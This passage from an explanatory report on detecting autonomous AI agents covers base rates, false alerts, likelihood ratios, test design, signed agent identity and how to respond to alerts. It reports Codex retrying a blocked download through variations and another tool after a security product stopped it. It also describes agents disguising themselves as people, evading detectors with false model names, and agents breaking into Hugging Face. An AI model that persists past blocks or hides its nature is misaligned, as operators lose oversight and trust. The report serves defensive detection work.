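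Axelsson did not expect intrusions to become common, and remarked that a network where they reached 30% of activity would have a serious problem. A software company, however, might be pleased if 30% of its programming sessions involved an agent, and a detector could find those agents with high precision. Agents acting without permission would probably still be rare there, so alerts about them would have the same difficulty as Axelsson's alarms.

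### Test results that look better than they are

Researchers often test detectors on data with an unrealistically high base rate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a method for detecting when an agent has failed at its task. Because 87% of the test runs were failures, precision was between 0.97 and 0.99. The paper calculates that in normal use, a true positive rate of 63.2% and a false positive rate of 10% would give a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did. It recommends choosing a threshold based on how many alerts a team can handle.

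Precision also depends on which harmless cases the detector encounters. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this for detectors of agents under an attacker's influence. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, so it usually gave an attacked run a higher score than a harmless one. Yet when 2% of runs were attacked, it raised 12.2 false alerts for each correct one.

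| Harmless runs in the test | Precision when 2% of runs are attacks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 11.7% |
| Ordinary runs, with 27% that are hard to tell from attacks | 7.6% |
| Only runs that are hard to tell from attacks | 3.9% |

The same caution applies to the behavioural rules that Canale and Soulis tested on a Windows laptop. The rule for script interpreters had a precision of 69%, but if only one program in 100 were an agent, the same error rates would give a precision of less than 2%. Three of the rule's four false alerts came from behavioural twins, so the false positive rate could be much lower on an accountant's laptop. It might not be much lower on a programmer's laptop, since the fourth false alert came from installing packages.

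Testing with too little variety in the harmless cases can also hide false alarms. Axelsson described a large test of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the research agency of the US military. Detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks, but false alarm rates did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected this was because the test used new attacks but the same kind of harmless traffic as before.

### Ordinary software and the three indicators

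The table lists seven kinds of ordinary software that a detector might mistake for an agent. Robotic process automation operates other programs through their user interfaces to do office work, such as copying totals from invoices into an accounting system. Accessibility tools include screen readers, dictation software and programs that let people control a computer with a single switch.

| Software | Orchestration | Model switching | Long task in steps | What would best separate it from an agent |
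|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | Sometimes, if many start on the hour | Rarely | Yes, over days or months | The same commands in the same order on every run |
| Build and test systems | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Steps that match a file written before the run |
| Data pipelines | Yes | Sometimes, if different stages use different models | Yes | The same next stage whatever the data contain, apart from prepared exceptions |
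| Crawlers | Yes | Rarely | Yes | A queue or fixed rule that determines the next page |
| Robotic process automation | Sometimes | Sometimes, if it uses models to read documents | Yes | A stop or a prepared alternative when a screen changes |
| API gateways | Yes, when they forward many customers' calls at once | Yes | Sometimes, if the log mixes customers' calls | Separate customers with unrelated goals |
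| Accessibility tools | No | Rarely | Sometimes | A person's input before each action |

For most of these, it is useful to observe how the software responds when conditions change. Suppose an update to the accounting system renames the field for the invoice total. Ordinary automation stops or follows an alternative that a programmer prepared. An agent might read the new labels and work out which field to use. This difference remains even if the ordinary program uses a model to read scanned invoices.

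Accessibility tools are harder to rule out remotely because only the person's device records the best evidence, which is their own input, such as a spoken word or a switch press. A website could ask visitors whether they use such tools, but the answer might reveal a disability.

A small detail can cause any of these programs to be flagged by mistake. Some developers store the address of their company's AI gateway in a setting that every program they start inherits. An early version of Canale and Soulis's detector treated any process with this setting as if it were connected to a model. It therefore flagged a simple script that repeatedly ran Git, a tool for tracking code changes, and never contacted a model. The next version required an actual connection and ignored inherited settings. This removed the false alert but made the detector less likely to recognise a real agent that reaches its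 model through such a gateway.

Cloudflare's rules for detecting fake Google and Bing crawlers can also flag legitimate software. The rules compare the name a website visitor gives with the address it comes from. According to Cloudflare's *Fake bot detection blocking legitimate requests*, they can block Bing's own site-checking tool, programs that run in Google's cloud, automated tests, and monitors that check whether a website is online.

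False alerts tend to repeat because ordinary software does the same thing every time. If 200 developers each install packages five times a day, a rule that flags package installation produces 1,000 false alerts a day from a single cause. One exception could remove all of them, but it might also hide an agent that installs packages. Cloudflare advises customers to limit exceptions to particular addresses, networks or parts of a site.

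### Three mistakes that need different evidence

A false alert can result from classifying a script as an agent, a supervised agent as autonomous, or an authorised agent as hostile. Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 sessions involve agents, of which 2,000 are unsupervised and 20 are hostile. A detector that flagged all 10,000 agents and nothing else would have a precision of 100% for agents, 20% for unsupervised agents and 0.2% for hostile ones. Recognising agents more accurately would not improve the last two figures.

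To avoid calling a script an agent, an observer needs evidence about what chose the steps. The table above lists some of it.

A supervised agent is easily mistaken for an autonomous one because supervision often leaves no trace. Sophos, a security company, found a case in its customers' records where a user had started Claude with an option that skips permission requests. The option shows that the agent did not wait for approval, but the user may still have been watching the screen. Websites have even less evidence. Maynard points out in *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site*, written for Akamai, that a person and an agent may both be active in one signed-in session.

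Whether an agent is hostile depends on what it has permission to do and what it is trying to achieve, but a detector may not be designed to assess either. In Cloudflare's *Bot Feedback Loop*, a service for reporting wrong bot scores, a false positive is a person's browser or app that Cloudflare scores as automated. Scoring a customer's shopping agent as automated is therefore not a false positive, even if the shop then blocks the agent and loses a sale.

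### Coding agents that triggered attack rules

Authorised agents can trigger security rules meant for attackers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* counts the customers' Windows computers on which an agent, or a program that an agent had started, did this during seven days in June 2026. Some of the rules block an action and others only record it.

| Type of rule | Largest categories, as shares of machines with a hit |
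|---|---|
| Blocks the action | Access to stored credentials 56.2%, running suspicious code 28.8%, running little-known programs 4.1% |
| Only records the action | Evasion 38.5%, contact resembling an attacker's control channel 34.0%, running suspicious code 11.1% |

The most common credential rule, which accounted for 42.6% of blocking hits in that category, flags programs that decrypt data stored by a web browser. Agents using GStack, a package of add-on skills that includes browser control, triggered this rule. Sophos analysts traced one such case from Claude Code through the browser skill to the blocked command and judged it almost certainly benign, because the agent was only automating a browser session.

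In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website. Sophos blocked the download because Codex used a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. Codex tried several variations and then another tool, which Sophos also blocked. Sophos remarks that such persistence used to distinguish an active attacker from a simple script. Changing approach after a failure is also one of the better signs of an agent, so a detector that looks for it will tend to flag both agents and human attackers.

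In one unclear case, Cursor, an AI code editor, tried to add a script to the Windows startup folder. The file name suggested an ordinary application, but Sophos did not have the script's contents, so it could not confirm what the script was for.

Sophos does not consider all of these hits mistakes. Decrypting stored browser data is risky whoever does it, and Sophos thinks some rules should keep blocking such actions. In these cases, the mistake is to read the alert as proof of an attack. Other rules need changes. One, more than five years old, looked for unusual command formatting that attackers used as a disguise. Agents now format commands in a similar way, so Sophos has adjusted the rule.

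The sample can't provide a false positive rate. It doesn't include the number of machines that ran agents without triggering a rule, so the percentages would be the same whether one machine in ten or one in 10,000 had a hit. It also includes no comparison with developers doing the same work by hand. Sophos calls the data a first look and says the shift in what triggers its rules is not large yet.

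### When analysts checked the cases

A second Sophos study, *Fake AI, real malware*, gives a better idea of precision because analysts reviewed each case individually. It covered 86 customer cases that Sophos staff had tagged as involving AI between July 2025 and June 2026.

| What the review found | Cases |
|---|---|
| Malicious activity involving AI | 34 |
| Harmless AI tools for developers | 25 |
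| A keyword related to AI that had no bearing on the case | 27 |

The tag's precision was therefore 34 out of 86, or about 40%. But nearly all of the 34 cases were criminals using the names of AI products to trick people, for example with fake installers for Claude. Over the year, Sophos confirmed no case in which an agent ran an attack with minimal human involvement.

The tag also missed four relevant cases that Sophos found through other investigations, including malware that someone had written with an AI coding agent. In its annual AI security report, Sophos (2026) says that AI assistance is invisible in the records of many incidents and is probably more common than any vendor can show. The base rate in the precision formula is therefore uncertain even for a company with access to many customers' computers.

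### AI visitors that triggered bad-bot rules

Thales, which sells bot protection under the Imperva brand, has comparable figures for websites. It classified 40% of the traffic it observed in 2025 as bad bots and 13% as harmless automation, and attributed the remaining 47% to people. It also reported how often AI visitors triggered its security rules. These visitors include crawlers, which collect data to train models, and fetchers, which retrieve pages or perform other actions in response to a user's prompt.

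| Rule | AI crawler sessions | AI fetcher sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-bot rules | 8.8% | 10.8% |
| Rules written by the website's owner | 11.9% | 7% |
| Rules against attempts to overload a site | 4% | 0.53% |

Thales interprets the first row as a sign that AI traffic is starting to behave like malicious automation. Another explanation is that rules written for scrapers also flag harmless fetchers. The report gives no results from a manual check of these sessions. The false positive rate would be 10.8% if all the fetcher sessions were harmless, and zero if all the flagged ones were abusive.

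The second row is easier to interpret. Many site owners don't want AI crawlers and have written rules to block them. When one of these rules blocks a crawler, even a polite one, it has worked as intended.

These figures cover only AI visitors that identified themselves or that Thales could otherwise detect, so they may not apply to undeclared agents. Some of the visitors may not have been AI. Fastly found that most traffic using the names of AI bots was genuine, but impostors sent millions of requests in one day.

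Thales has a commercial interest in showing that bots are a growing threat. The report repeatedly recommends Imperva's products, and Chang (2026), who promotes the report on the company's blog in *Bad Bots in the Agentic Age*, is the vice president responsible for application security products. One of the report's most striking figures is a rise in blocked AI-driven requests from 2 million to 25 million a day. According to a footnote, Thales expanded its coverage of AI bots in 2025, so some of the increase may come from better detection.

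### Who bears the cost of false alerts

Developers lose time when a security tool blocks legitimate work, as Codex's user did. They can also lose users if a scanner wrongly labels their software malicious. *MalTool* (2026) tested scanners on harmless tools that developers had written for agents. Two scanners, from Tencent and AntGroup, flagged 30% to more than 50% of the tools in most categories. Two of the researchers examined a random sample of 200 tools flagged by a combined scanner and found no explicit malicious behaviour. VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, flagged none of the harmless tools, but the scanners were generally not very good at finding malicious ones.

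Canale and Soulis argue that a false alert takes up a few minutes of a security analyst's time, but a false notice from a detector like theirs interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong. They expect users would stop trusting a detector within a day if it interrupted every build.

A filter may block security researchers for studying attacks, as happened to Hugging Face's responders after the July intrusion. The responders were able to switch to a model on their own hardware, but a smaller organisation might not have had that option.

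Small online services can wrongly flag legitimate software or have their own software flagged. If a website's protection blocks the monitor that checks whether the site is online, the owner may receive a false outage warning. Small sites may also find it harder to correct mistakes, since Cloudflare offers its Bot Feedback Loop only to customers of its enterprise bot management service.

Shops can lose customers as well. According to Maynard, shoppers have complained that their agents could not complete a purchase, usually because the shop's defences scored the agent as automation. This differs from a deliberate ban, such as Amazon's decision in September to cut off Meta's agent Muse. Akamai sells tools for managing agents, and Maynard gives no count of the complaints.

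People who use assistive software could face a higher risk of false alerts. Someone who dictates an address may enter it all at once, and someone who navigates by keyboard may never move the mouse. Wang and colleagues' classifier learnt to recognise agents partly by similar signs. Akamai's model also misclassified some people as agents because they left after one click, so a detector may need more activity than some visitors provide. There appears to be no published false positive rate for people who use assistive software, and one can't be estimated from a test on 56 students. A CAPTCHA lets most people correct a false alert, but it may be difficult or impossible for someone who can't see it.

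The harm from a mistaken flag depends largely on the response to it. When the fleet of cloud browsers visited the telecom carrier's sites, Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the fleet's transactions as automated but not malicious, according to Help Net Security, and the traffic continued under monitoring. Monitoring would not have harmed a customer flagged by mistake, but a block could have stopped them from paying a bill.

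### The cost of missed agents

A detector that rarely flags anything will annoy few people, but it may miss serious abuse. At one consumer brand, Cequence's behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days. About 82% of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. These figures come from a vendor and cover all bots, not just agents, but they show how much a cautious threshold could let through.

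Making an exception for well-known agents carries a similar risk. In one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits that used the name of a popular consumer agent. All of them were failed attempts by attackers to sign in with stolen passwords. Admitting every visitor with that name would have avoided blocking real agents, but it would also have let the attackers in.

Failing to detect bots can be expensive even without a break-in. Thales describes a health insurer that lost about $300,000 in 20 days because bots repeatedly requested text-message login codes for fake accounts. Thales does not say that language models were involved, and the insurer would have lost the same amount whether or not they were.

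The harm from a missed agent varies more than the effort of checking an alert. In the first example of this section, the detector left nearly 990,000 sessions unflagged, and only five of them were agents. An unflagged session was therefore almost certainly not an agent, but one of those five could have done as much damage as the intrusion at Hugging Face.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation, argues that acceptable precision depends on the cost of acting on an alert and the harm this prevents. For instance, phoning to confirm a large bank transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls can. In the first example, an analyst has to check about 106 alerts for each agent found. At $5 per check, finding one agent costs about $530, which is worthwhile if it prevents more than $530 of harm on average. Blocking every flagged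 session would be much harder to justify, because it would block about 105 other visitors for each agent.

*Evaluating Deception* also suggests limiting checks to the most important decisions, where the base rate may be higher. Suppose 80 of the 100 agents try to change payment details, and only 20,000 of the 1,000,000 sessions involve such a change. Checking only those sessions would leave the other 20 agents unchecked, but the same detector would find 76 of the 80 and raise about 199 false alerts, for a precision of about 28%.

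## How should indicators be combined and a detector tested?

Undeclared agents are uncommon, so a single indicator rarely gives convincing evidence of one, and an observer may want to combine several. The calculation is simplest with odds, the ratio of cases that have a property to cases that don't. If 100 of 1,000,000 sessions involve an undeclared agent, the odds for a randomly chosen session are 1 to 9,999.

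### How an indicator changes the odds

An indicator's likelihood ratio is its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate. Multiplying the odds before the observation (the prior odds) by this ratio gives the odds after it.

An indicator with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% has a likelihood ratio of 95. If the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, it raises them to 95 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.94%. A second indicator with the same ratio, independent of the first, raises the odds to 9,025 to 9,999, a probability of about 47%. A third such indicator, independent of the first two, would raise the probability to about 99%.

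A ratio close to 1 barely changes the odds. In the earlier invented example, 40% of agent sessions and 30% of other sessions switched models, which gives a ratio of about 1.33. It would take about 32 independent indicators of that strength to raise odds of 1 to 9,999 to roughly even.

A missing indicator is evidence too. Its ratio is the share of agents that lack the indicator divided by the share of other cases that lack it. For an indicator found in 95% of agents and 1% of other cases, this is 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05. If the first indicator is present and the second is absent, the combined ratio is about 4.8, and the probability falls back to about 0.05%. A detector that only adds up the indicators it finds will score such sessions too high.

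### Why the three indicators overlap

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the indicators are independent both among agents and among non-agents. Orchestration, model switching and task decomposition probably aren't independent in either group. A single agent harness can split a goal among subagents, give them different models and keep a list of steps. A data pipeline that calls models through a gateway can also produce all three patterns if it starts many workers, sends easy records to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model, and processes everything in stages.

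Suppose the first indicator flags 95 of the 100 agents and 9,999 other sessions. The second indicator also has a false positive rate of 1% when measured alone, but the result of combining them depends on how many of those 9,999 sessions also show the second indicator.

| Share of the 9,999 false alerts that also show the second indicator | Agents with both | Other sessions with both | Precision |
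|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 40% (many are pipelines with a gateway) | 90 | 4,000 | 2.2% |
| 100% (the same software causes both) | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

In the middle row, the second indicator's ratio is 0.95/0.40 among sessions that already show the first, so the correct multiplier is about 2.4, not 95.

An observer with enough labelled sessions can count how often each combination of indicators occurs instead of assuming that the indicators are independent. Three indicators that are each present or absent have eight possible combinations. The likelihood ratio for a combination is the share of agent sessions that show it divided by the share of other sessions that show it.

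Showing that a detector rarely raises false alerts takes a lot of data. If it raises none in n ordinary sessions, the upper 95% confidence limit for its false positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 ordinary sessions without a false alert. The sessions also have to differ from one another, since a detector that raises no alerts in 30,000 runs of the same nightly backup could still often flag other programs.

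Some other software can be mistaken for an agent. Behaviour that this software would not produce, such as creating new subtasks to suit many different errors, is stronger evidence of an agent than a third pattern that it would also produce.

### A fair test

An agent detector should be tested in conditions similar to those in which it will be used. Six features would make the test's results much more informative.

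1. The harmless cases include ordinary automation that resembles agents, such as pipelines with model gateways, build systems and scripts that control a browser.
2. The same agent does the same tasks with and without a person supervising. If a detector gives both sets of runs the same scores, it may recognise agents but it can't recognise autonomy.
3. Some agents and harnesses never appear in the training data. A random split puts sessions from every harness on both sides, so a classifier can succeed by memorising each harness's habits.
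4. The test data are more recent than the training data, and the researchers choose the threshold before they see them.
5. The labels come from the operators' own logs, which record what ran and when a person stepped in.
6. The results include precision at several base rates, such as 10%, 1% and 0.01%, with the counts behind them.

Labels can be uncertain. Help Net Security reports that the 3.51 million login attempts Cequence blocked at a consumer brand were unauthorised. Cequence describes them as an attack by agents and automation tools, but adds that these were part of home-automation platforms, connectors for AI assistants and custom developer tools, with real end users behind them. Researchers might disagree about whether to label such a request an attack or a customer's attempt to control a device at home, because the requests alone don't show which it was.

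Companies have some independent records they can use to label their employees' agents. In Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, Zohaib Ahmed, the chief executive of Resemble AI, recommends starting with the logs of permissions employees have granted to outside apps. An agent that reads someone's email needs such a permission. The log shows that an app had access, but it doesn't show whether a model chose what the app did.

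### How published studies measure up

The browser study by Choudhary and colleagues shows how much test design matters. It split the sessions at random, so it trained and tested its classifiers on the same model, automation tool and ten web tasks.

The simulated bots also made the test easier in one respect. The share of clicks that followed a sudden pointer jump averaged about 55% for the simulated scripts and was zero in all 1,025 agent sessions. It would probably be zero for a real Playwright script too. Choudhary and colleagues say their agent results don't depend on the simulated bots because the recordings of people and agents were real, but that defence is fair only for the comparison between agents and people.

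The study's confidence interval is also too narrow because it counts each recording ten times. The team pooled 22,990 predictions, none of which missed an agent, and calculated a detection rate between 99.984% and 100%. These predictions came from 2,299 recordings, and counting each recording once would put the lower bound at about 99.84%. Some of the recordings also appear to have been in the training data.

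One pair of features detected every agent in a test set with a precision of 99.4%, which corresponds to wrongly flagging about one of the 308 people and bots. At the same error rate, precision would be about 76% if one session in 100 involved an agent and 3% if one in 10,000 did. Both of these figures are rough because they rest on a single mistake.

Other studies meet individual parts of the design, but no published study appears to meet all six.

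| Part of the test | Closest published example | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary automation | Canale and Soulis ran nine ordinary workloads, including three behavioural twins | Fixed workflows that call a model, and a larger sample |
| Supervised and unsupervised runs | No known example | Recordings of the same agent under both conditions |
| Withheld agents | Zhang and colleagues included 166 GPTs outside their main group | A clear statement that the classifier had not trained on them |
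| Later data | *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* tested new models with a threshold fixed in advance | The same kind of test for agents |
| Reliable labels | Wang and colleagues gave each visitor a private copy of their website | Operators' logs from real traffic |
| Several base rates | *Structural Baselines* calculated precision at 5% and 1% | The same calculation for agent detectors |

The second row is the most serious gap for detecting autonomy. Researchers could fill it with fairly little effort by recording a coding agent twice on each task, once with a developer reviewing its work and once without.

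### Detectors go out of date

A detector's accuracy can change when the agents it targets change. Skyvern's developers, for example, could alter its typing rhythm by editing one number in its source code. Choudhary and colleagues expect other tools that control Chrome through the same protocol to lack the same mouse movements, but they know of no study that has compared these tools. They also expect agents that don't use the protocol to need different detectors.

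Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has more than 800 entries and grows by about 50 a week, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*. A classifier that recognises only the agents in its training data would soon miss many new ones.

Established agents also take on new tasks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, among the established agents Cequence tracked, the share of visits involving an action such as signing in or buying something rose from 1.4% in May 2026 to 13% by November. Training data from May would have included very few purchases by agents, so a detector trained on it might treat a purchase as a sign of a person.

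Agents may also adapt to detection, which makes it less accurate. False model names lowered the accuracy of one of Pasquini and colleagues' tests. Blocking can hide such a decline. If a website blocks every agent it recognises, only the agents its detector misses remain, and the number of alerts may fall while the number of agents rises.

Ahmed predicts that metadata such as location and internet address will stop being useful for recognising people within six months. This is one executive's forecast, unsupported by measurements. An operator can check its detector by running a few known agents and ordinary scripts through it every week and after each major browser or agent update. A sudden change in their scores would show that the old error rates no longer apply.

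### How an agent can prove its identity

A website can rely on an agent to declare itself instead of inferring that a visitor is an agent. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for doing this with cryptographic signatures. The current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), works as follows.

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
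2. When the agent requests a page, it uses the private key to sign parts of the request. These include the name of the website, the address of the operator's public key, and the times when the signature was created and will expire.
3. The website fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. It lets the website reliably recognise the same key holder again, even if the agent moves to a different internet address. Meunier and Major stress that the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. It also doesn't show whether a person is supervising.

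The proof has limits. A signature that covers only the website's name isn't tied to one page, so a copied signature works across the site until it expires, which the draft recommends should take no more than 24 hours. Operators also can't cancel a stolen key immediately, because websites may continue to accept it until they refresh their stored copies. A badly behaved operator can start again under a new address. The protocol is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

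A missing signature is only weak evidence that a session is human. The working group for the Web Bot Auth standard began only in early 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*. Google signs some requests from some of its agents and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses as well, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. If agents signed 20% of their sessions and people signed none, the likelihood ratio for an unsigned session would be 0.80/1, or 0.8, which would hardly change the odds that it came from an agent.

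Signatures and behaviour therefore help detect different kinds of agent. Ahmed divides agents into those that declare themselves, those that don't but make no effort to hide, and those disguised as people. A signature can identify the first group from the first request and stays just as accurate when a browser changes. Only behaviour can reveal the other two groups. Signed traffic is a poor training set for finding them, because operators who sign their requests may run quite different agents from operators who don't.

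A website can also use each method to check the other. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that operators publish a card with their agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests. If the stated purpose is to collect pages for a search index, a website has good reason to question a series of login attempts from that agent, even with a valid signature.

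### Names without signatures

Most agents that declare themselves do so with a name in the request, which any program can copy, so the name is weak evidence that a visit is genuine. Help Net Security reports that the marketplace attack in October involved 414,210 sign-in visits under a consumer agent's name, about one and a half times as many as all the genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week. Even if all those genuine visits had gone to the marketplace under the same name, only about 40% of the visits with that name would have been genuine.

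The attackers' behaviour was much more informative. In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits in mid-October, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products. The marketplace's impostors only tried to sign in, and always failed. One failed login could come from a customer's agent with an old password, but hundreds of thousands of visits containing only failed logins are very hard to explain that way.

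Cequence found the same problem with other names. Of the visits made under the names of Perplexity's agents, 63% were attempts to find secrets such as keys and configuration files, although Cequence warns that this doesn't implicate Perplexity. The data cover only Cequence's customers.

Requiring a signature from any visitor using the agent's name would have stopped the marketplace impostors, provided that the genuine agent signed all its requests. If it signed only some, as Google's agents do, the website would also have turned away real customers' agents.

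### Matching the response to the evidence

A website or company has options between ignoring an alert and blocking the visitor. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* gives website owners the choice to allow, challenge, delay or block even traffic with a valid signature.

| Response | When it is reasonable | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Record the activity | One weak indicator, such as a change of model | Storage and some loss of privacy |
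| Ask the operator | Several indicators, or a declared agent that departs from its stated purpose | A few minutes of someone's time |
| Slow the activity down | Good evidence of automation and a heavy load on the service | A delay |
| Require confirmation | A possible agent is about to make a payment or change an account | An extra step |
| Block | Strong evidence of harm, or a serious risk that nobody could undo | Lost work, customers or access |

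A company can usually ask the employee whose computer produced the alert. A website may have only an internet address and not know whom to ask. In that case, a signature linked to a published contact would help.

The likelihood ratio can also help decide whether to block an action. Blocking makes sense when the odds that the action is harmful, multiplied by the harm that a block would prevent, exceed the loss from blocking a harmless action. At odds of 95 to 9,999, the harm prevented must be more than about 105 times that loss, and at 9,025 to 9,999, more than about 1.1 times. This calculation requires the odds that the action is harmful, which may be far lower than the odds that the visitor is an agent.

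### The dispute over early blocking

The main argument for blocking high-risk actions early is that an agent can delete a database or send a payment long before a manual review begins. The agents that broke into Hugging Face probably had a day or two before anyone responded. In a survey by Cequence and the research firm EMA, 32% of organisations could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work (Global Security Mag, *New Cequence & EMA Research*).

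Darktrace, a security company, makes a similar argument from a phishing case. Its software recommended disabling a compromised account, but the customer's settings required a person to approve the action. Darktrace, which sells the automatic response, says that using it would have greatly reduced the attackers' opportunity. The case didn't involve AI agents, but the same delay would do at least as much harm against a faster attacker.

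The argument against early blocking is that the evidence at that point is often weak. Sophos found that a popular add-on for coding agents triggers a rule meant for password thieves, and an automatic block stops the agent's work whether or not it is harmful. A block can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Cloudflare gives the example of Ezra, an imaginary assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses Ezra to guess passwords, a bank that sees only Ezra has to ban all four. In November, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, an identity company, proposed a system that would let websites tell apart the users of a shared agent. Both companies could benefit if websites adopt it.

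The cost of a mistaken block also changes from week to week. During early holiday sales in November, 3% of the agent visits that Cequence observed ended in a purchase, compared with 0.2% normally. At the same false positive rate, shops would therefore have lost about 15 times as many sales per agent visit.

Early intervention is most justified when it affects a single action and is reversible. For example, a bank can hold a payment to a new recipient for an hour without closing the customer's account or banning the agent. Cequence advises businesses to reserve extra checks for payments, new payees and changes to who controls an account. If a bank requires confirmation from everyone who adds a payee, it doesn't need to detect agents at that step, and a detector's false alerts can't single anyone out.

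But the confirmation has to reach a person. The fleet of cloud browsers at the telecom carrier completed multi-factor authentication, the extra login step that often involves a code sent to a phone, so a correct code doesn't prove that the customer knows what the agent is about to do. A message stating the amount and the recipient gives the customer a better chance to object, unless the agent can also read and answer the customer's messages.
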